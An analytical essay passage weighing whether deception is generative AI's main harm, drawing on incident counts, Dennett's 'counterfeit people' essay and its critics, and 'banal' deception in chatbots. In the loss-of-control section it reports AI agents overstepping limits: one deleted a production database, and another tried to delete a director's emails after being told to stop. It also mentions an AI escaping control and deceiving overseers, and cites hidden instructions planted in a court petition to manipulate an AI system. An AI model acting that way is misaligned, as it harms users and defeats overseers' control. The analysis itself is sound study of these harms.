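The duty to mark AI output can expose deceivers without their cooperation, because the provider adds the watermark. This works against careless forgers who use popular tools, such as the people behind the 13 items in which Full Fact found a watermark. The rules may also cover voice-cloning software, but a frightened mother can't run a detector during a phone call.

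The code exempts text of under 200 tokens from watermarking, which leaves out most short propaganda posts. Musser allowed only 40 tokens for a post. Propagandists who write longer pieces can switch to an open model that adds no watermark, which would cost them little by Musser's estimates.

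## Whether deception deserves to be called the main harm

Labelling a picture as fake does little for a schoolgirl whose classmates are passing round a nude picture of her that they already know is fake. Her case is a problem for the priority claim, that deception matters more than the other harms generative AI does. How serious the problem is depends on what "main" means.

Someone who calls deception the main harm could mean that it is:

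- the most frequent harm;
- the most severe, because it does the most damage in total or could lead to the worst disaster;
- common to most other harms, which would then shrink if deception stopped;
- the most distinctive of generative AI, because older technology did much less of it.

Suppose AI contributes to 900 frauds in a year, costing $1,000 each, and to one ransomware attack that costs $5 million. Fraud is more frequent, but the attack does over five times as much damage as all the frauds combined. Deception is common to both harms if the attackers got in by sending an employee a false email, but not if they exploited a software flaw. Both crimes are older than generative AI, so neither harm is distinctive of it.

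### What incident counts show

In an early count from Google, *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected 191 cases of misuse that the media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024, and sorted them by tactic and goal. Because one case could involve several tactics, they counted 249 uses of a tactic. Impersonating a real person was the most common tactic, at 55 uses (22%). Inventing a person and fabricating evidence, such as a picture of an event that never happened, each made up 12%. Together with altering pictures of real people and counterfeiting brands, these forms of imitation made up 55% of the total. Four of the impersonations were parodies that weren't meant to fool anyone.

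Marchal and colleagues found that people who misuse AI mostly use it to deceive. But they counted only deliberate misuse and left out accidents such as invented facts, so their findings can't show that deception is most of the harm AI does.

Newer figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public archive built largely from news reports. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) grouped the 148 incidents added from May to July into categories, having earlier done the same for the 109 added from February to April. Some categories changed slightly between the two, so the table merges a few.

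| Kind of incident | Added February to April 2026 | Added May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation for money | 22 | 27 |
| Political deception and influence | 16 | 25 |
| Errors in court filings, journalism and official documents | 10 | 19 |
| Sexual images and sexual harassment | 11 | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dependence | 9 | 11 |
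| AI agents and cyberattacks | 12 | 11 |
| Vehicles, robots and medical devices | 7 | 18 |
| Policing and other public decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Jobs, prices, profiling and gambling | 3 | 5 |

Scams are the largest group in both periods, and together with political deception they make up 35% of the incidents in each. But Atherton warns that the groups' sizes don't show how often harms occur. He had searched for older stories from Kosovo that the foreign press had missed, and 14 of the 25 political incidents in the later batch are about Kosovo. Without those 14, scams and political deception fall to 28% of that batch.

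The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify the same archive, so it isn't independent evidence. One version attributes 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, and 57% of those reported in 2025. Of the 426 malicious incidents, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

An archive of news reports favours newsworthy harms, so it is more likely to include a deepfake of a finance minister than a translator who gets a little less work each month. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the archive never gained more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in a year, though AI has clearly affected more jobs than that count suggests. The archive also misses small errors. If 100 million people ask a chatbot one question a day and 1% of the answers are wrong, that makes a million errors a day, and hardly any will reach a newspaper. Deception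 is therefore probably the most frequent kind of *deliberate* harm that people report, but this falls well short of showing that it is the main harm of generative AI.

Counting incidents also gives each one the same weight. In the later batch, a fake kidnapping call to a mother in the San Francisco Bay Area, probably Deborah Del Mastro, counts as one incident. So does a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. TechRound, a trade news site, reports 37 cases of violent or unsafe content in 2025. These were rarer than other kinds, but the researchers at Cybernews considered them the most severe.

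### Dennett's counterfeit people

Dennett's claim about the "most dangerous artifacts in human history" concerns severity, and he supported it with a comparison to money. A forged banknote costs whoever is left holding it, but it also harms everyone else who relies on the currency, because they can no longer accept a note without wondering about it. Dennett (2023), in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay for The Atlantic, argued roughly as follows:

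1. Societies have punished counterfeiters severely because forgery undermines the trust that societies depend on.
2. AI now lets anybody make counterfeit people who can pass for real online.
3. People can hardly help treating anything that talks sensibly as a person, and even experts struggle to resist.
4. Trust will suffer even if people learn to expose the fakes, because friends and relatives will have to test one another whenever they talk online.
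5. The powerful can use counterfeit people to control the public's attention. Citizens will then accept policies that make them easier still to manipulate, or will stop paying attention, and democracy needs their informed consent.
6. Unlike nuclear bombs, counterfeit people can reproduce, and the most effective ones will multiply.

Dennett wanted governments to ban both making counterfeit people and passing them on. He proposed that phones and computers detect a watermark modelled on the pattern that stops scanners from copying banknotes. He also said it would be reassuring if executives risked spending the rest of their lives in prison.

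The second and third premises have held up well. In the small study of text conversations, for instance, people who had no warning did little better than chance at recognising a chatbot. The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which has the least support. Chatbots have changed opinions in experiments, but nobody has shown that they have led a population to give up its freedom. The sixth premise explains why counterfeit people might be hard to contain, but it doesn't explain why they would do more damage than a bomb, since computer viruses also reproduce.

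The comparison with money works both for and against Dennett. He pointed out that hardly anyone examines a $20 bill. If one bill in 10,000 is forged, accepting one without looking costs a fifth of a cent on average, so people are right not to bother. This suggests that a society can live with some forgery. But a forged bill can't cost its holder more than $20, while a scammer impersonating a woman's daughter can take everything she has in the bank. On the other hand, the mother knows a great deal about her daughter, which can help her detect the scam, and a shopkeeper has no such knowledge of a bill's history. The comparison therefore fits strangers on the internet better than families.

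### What Dennett's critics replied

The philosopher Eric Schliesser, who commented on a draft of the essay, doubts its premise about money. In *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), he argues that forgery mainly hurt the ruler, who wanted to control the currency in which he collected taxes and paid salaries. Forged coins could even help trade when gold and silver were scarce. States stopped executing forgers as power passed from monarchs to parliaments, which suggests that the harsh penalties had protected the monarch more than the public.

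Tim Worstall, one of Schliesser's readers, pointed out in reply that a coin made of cheap metal destroys confidence in the currency, while a good coin from an unauthorised mint only costs the ruler his fee. A fake person who wants your savings is much more like the cheap-metal coin, so Dennett can keep a narrower version of his premise.

Schliesser also denies that democracy depends on informed consent. He argues that nobody in a large society can know enough about everything, and that parties, the press, interest groups and officials make up for what voters don't know. That is a fair description of how democracies work, but those institutions can be fooled too, so relying on them solves only part of the problem. The Iranian operators who invented seven journalists got almost 100 articles past real editors.

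Schliesser worries mainly that governments will overreact. Passwords, passports and two-factor verification already protect people against impostors, and politicians still vote in person. A government frightened of counterfeit people could build a surveillance system to check that everybody is real, and so destroy the freedom Dennett wanted to protect. Schliesser does want new laws, but he wants them carefully drafted.

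A different objection appeared in the comments at Daily Nous. Dennett had argued for decades that we can treat a system as having beliefs and desires whenever this helps us predict what it will do, an approach he called the intentional stance. If this approach works for a chatbot, what is counterfeit about it? Other commenters answered that Dennett never thought having beliefs was enough to make something a person. Even a thermostat, which plainly isn't a person, has something like beliefs to a very slight degree.

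The academic John Danaher agrees that the objection fails. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, he adds that armies of artificial people would be worrying even if they were real persons, because their owners could control and multiply them more easily than human followers. But he questions the motives of some educated critics of AI. Several studies found that generative AI raised the productivity of less skilled workers most, and he suspects that these critics dislike losing their advantage. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't make Dennett wrong, as Danaher more or less concedes.

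Danaher's stronger objection is a remark near the end that many kinds of AI can threaten freedom without resembling people. A government that tracks its citizens with cameras and facial recognition can control them without deceiving them, and may prefer that they know they are being watched. Someone could therefore accept everything Dennett said about the value of freedom and still think surveillance is the greater threat.

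### Harms that need no deceived victim

We can judge how much a harm depends on deception by asking how much of it would remain if everybody knew the truth. Most fraud would disappear, but several other harms would hardly change.

Sexual images made without consent are the clearest case of harm that doesn't depend mainly on deception. In the harassment cases that Marchal and colleagues found, the targets of these images were all women and girls, and high-school students had used the images for bullying. Half of the 22 uses of such images in their data were meant to make money, often through services that "undress" people in photographs for a fee. The customers know the images are fake because they ordered them. Atherton lists an incident in which somebody reportedly made and sold sexual images of at least 400 minors at a school in Zacatecas, Mexico. He argues that such images are harmful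 in themselves and practically impossible to take back once they circulate. False belief can add to the harm, for instance when an employer thinks a picture is real, but most of the harm would remain even if a watermark made it clear to everyone that the image was fake.

Lost work doesn't depend on deception either, and it could easily cause larger financial losses than fraud. The AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 came to $893 million, or a year's pay for about 15,000 people earning $60,000. If AI put more Americans than that out of work for a year, their lost wages would exceed the reported losses. Since most victims of fraud never report it, the true threshold might be ten times as high, but 150,000 people is only about one American worker in a thousand. The comparison is crude because it leaves out the distress of fraud victims and what employers and customers gain from cheaper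 work.

People can also come to depend on a chatbot that they know isn't human, without anyone deceiving them. Atherton describes a user who customised ChatGPT as a "boyfriend", spent more than 20 hours a week with it, and grieved whenever it lost track of their earlier conversations.

Some cyberattacks rely on deceiving people, as phishing emails do, but an attacker who finds a flaw in a program need not deceive anyone. Some attackers now mislead machines instead. In Brazil, someone reportedly hid instructions in a petition to a labour court to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. This looks a lot like deception, but it counts only if Galileu can hold a false belief.

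Loss of control over AI systems is the hardest harm to rank. The incidents in the archive are mostly small. One coding agent reportedly deleted a company's production database, and another agent tried to delete the emails of a director of AI safety research at Meta even though she had told it to stop. People who rank this harm first are worried about what more capable systems might do. A 0.1% chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people means 100,000 expected deaths, far more than anyone has attributed to deepfakes.

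Atherton argues in his February roundup that the dominant threat is "industrialized plausibility" rather than superintelligence. This reasonably summarizes the archive, but an archive of past incidents can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Schliesser considers human extinction through AI much more far-fetched than Dennett's scenario, and if he is right about the odds, deception could still be the main harm. The disagreement about severity is mostly about these probabilities, and counting deepfakes won't settle it. An AI system that escaped control might well deceive its overseers, but most of the harm would come from what it did next.

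Deception is essential to the first two groups of harms in the table but occurs only occasionally in most of the rest, so it is not strictly common to most other harms.

### What is distinctive about generative AI

The claim that deception is the main harm of generative AI is strongest if "main" means most distinctive. Facial recognition can lead to an innocent person's arrest, for example, but it can't impersonate a member of her family. Judith Simon, in her essay for the Blog of the APA, says that nearly all AI built on large amounts of data raises problems of privacy, bias and surveillance. She thinks deception is different, because generative AI either creates new forms of it or makes old ones drastically worse. People can be wrong about whether they are talking to a human, what an AI system can do, the content it produces, and how it works.

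The case for calling fake sexual images a distinctive harm is nearly as strong, though. *Generative AI's Impact & Paths Forward* (Fergusson, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2023), a report by the American privacy group EPIC, traces modern deepfakes to 2017. Many of the early ones put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers, and their makers had to build and train a model first. Later services needed only a few pictures or a written request. Fakes became easier to make, which helped forgers but also helped people who made sexual images without trying to fool anybody.

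A program that can chat convincingly for months can be used to run a romance fraud, but it can also become the boyfriend of someone who knows it is a program. Generative AI is new in that it makes convincing imitation cheap to produce. Deception is perhaps the most common harmful use of such imitation, but people can also do harm with imitations that everyone recognises as imitations.

### Falsehoods nobody intended

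Chatbots produce falsehoods that neither their users nor their developers intended. South Africa's draft national AI policy reportedly cited sources that don't exist. In Canada, a Google search summary reportedly linked a musician to sexual offences he had not committed, and he lost a concert. The organisers presumably believed the false claim and acted on it, though nobody had set out to mislead them.

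Counting the 29 errors in formal documents as deception, along with the scams and political incidents, raises deception's share of the two batches from 35% to 46%, although the number of people harmed stays the same.

Some of these cases do involve a deceiver. A lawyer who files a brief full of invented precedents may have believed the chatbot, in which case he made a careless mistake. But if he never asked himself whether the precedents were real, he is like Michael, who vouched for a bridge he knew nothing about. A company may also encourage people to think its chatbot is looking up existing documents when it is composing new text, which Simon lists as a separate form of deception. That confusion is a little more understandable now that many chatbots do search the web.

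Simon would also count unintended cases as deception, and she compares them to discrimination. Some legal doctrines hold an employer responsible for a practice that disadvantages one group, regardless of intent, and she wants AI developers to be held responsible in the same way for false beliefs their systems cause. She admits that this makes it harder to distinguish being deceived from making a mistake.

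Her analogy is a good argument for holding developers responsible, but they can be held responsible without calling every error deception. Product liability law often makes a manufacturer pay for a dangerous product without proof of bad intent. Errors and deception also need different remedies, because making a model more accurate will reduce the number of precedents it invents but won't stop a fraudster from using it.

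### "Banal" deception

The other borderline case is a chatbot whose design leads people to mistake what they are talking to. The media scholar Simone Natale calls this "banal" deception, meaning deception that is part of how a technology ordinarily works. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots and contrasts it with "dark patterns", the tricks in a website's layout that push people into choices they didn't intend, such as giving up their privacy. A chatbot can mislead people without such tricks, because the typing dots, sympathetic phrases and agreeable manner that make it pleasant to use also encourage people to respond to it as they would to a person.

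Natale argues that users take part in their own deception by filling the gaps with their social expectations. This was already true of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Simon recalls that people credited it with empathy even when they knew it was only a program, which alarmed its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum.

How much of this is deception depends on what the user believes. Someone who thinks a human is typing holds a false belief, which a notice that the chatbot is a machine can correct. Someone who knows it is a machine but believes it cares about him may also be mistaken, and the notice won't help. A third user may believe neither thing and still become attached, as people do to characters in a novel. She isn't deceived, even if the attachment hurts her.

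Narwane and colleagues illustrate the danger with *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his main companion and responded to his suicidal thoughts in ways that deepened his dependence and discouraged him from seeking help. Narwane and colleagues classify this as banal deception, because developers design chatbots to be agreeable rather than to do harm. But the harm his parents describe could have happened even if he understood what ChatGPT was. Calling it deception may direct attention to the wrong remedy, since he would have learned nothing new from the European rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI.

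This position paper has no experiment of its own, so it can't show how common such dependence is. It proposes that auditors find out by following people's conversations over a long period. That would be slow, expensive and intrusive, whereas a single screenshot can show whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine.
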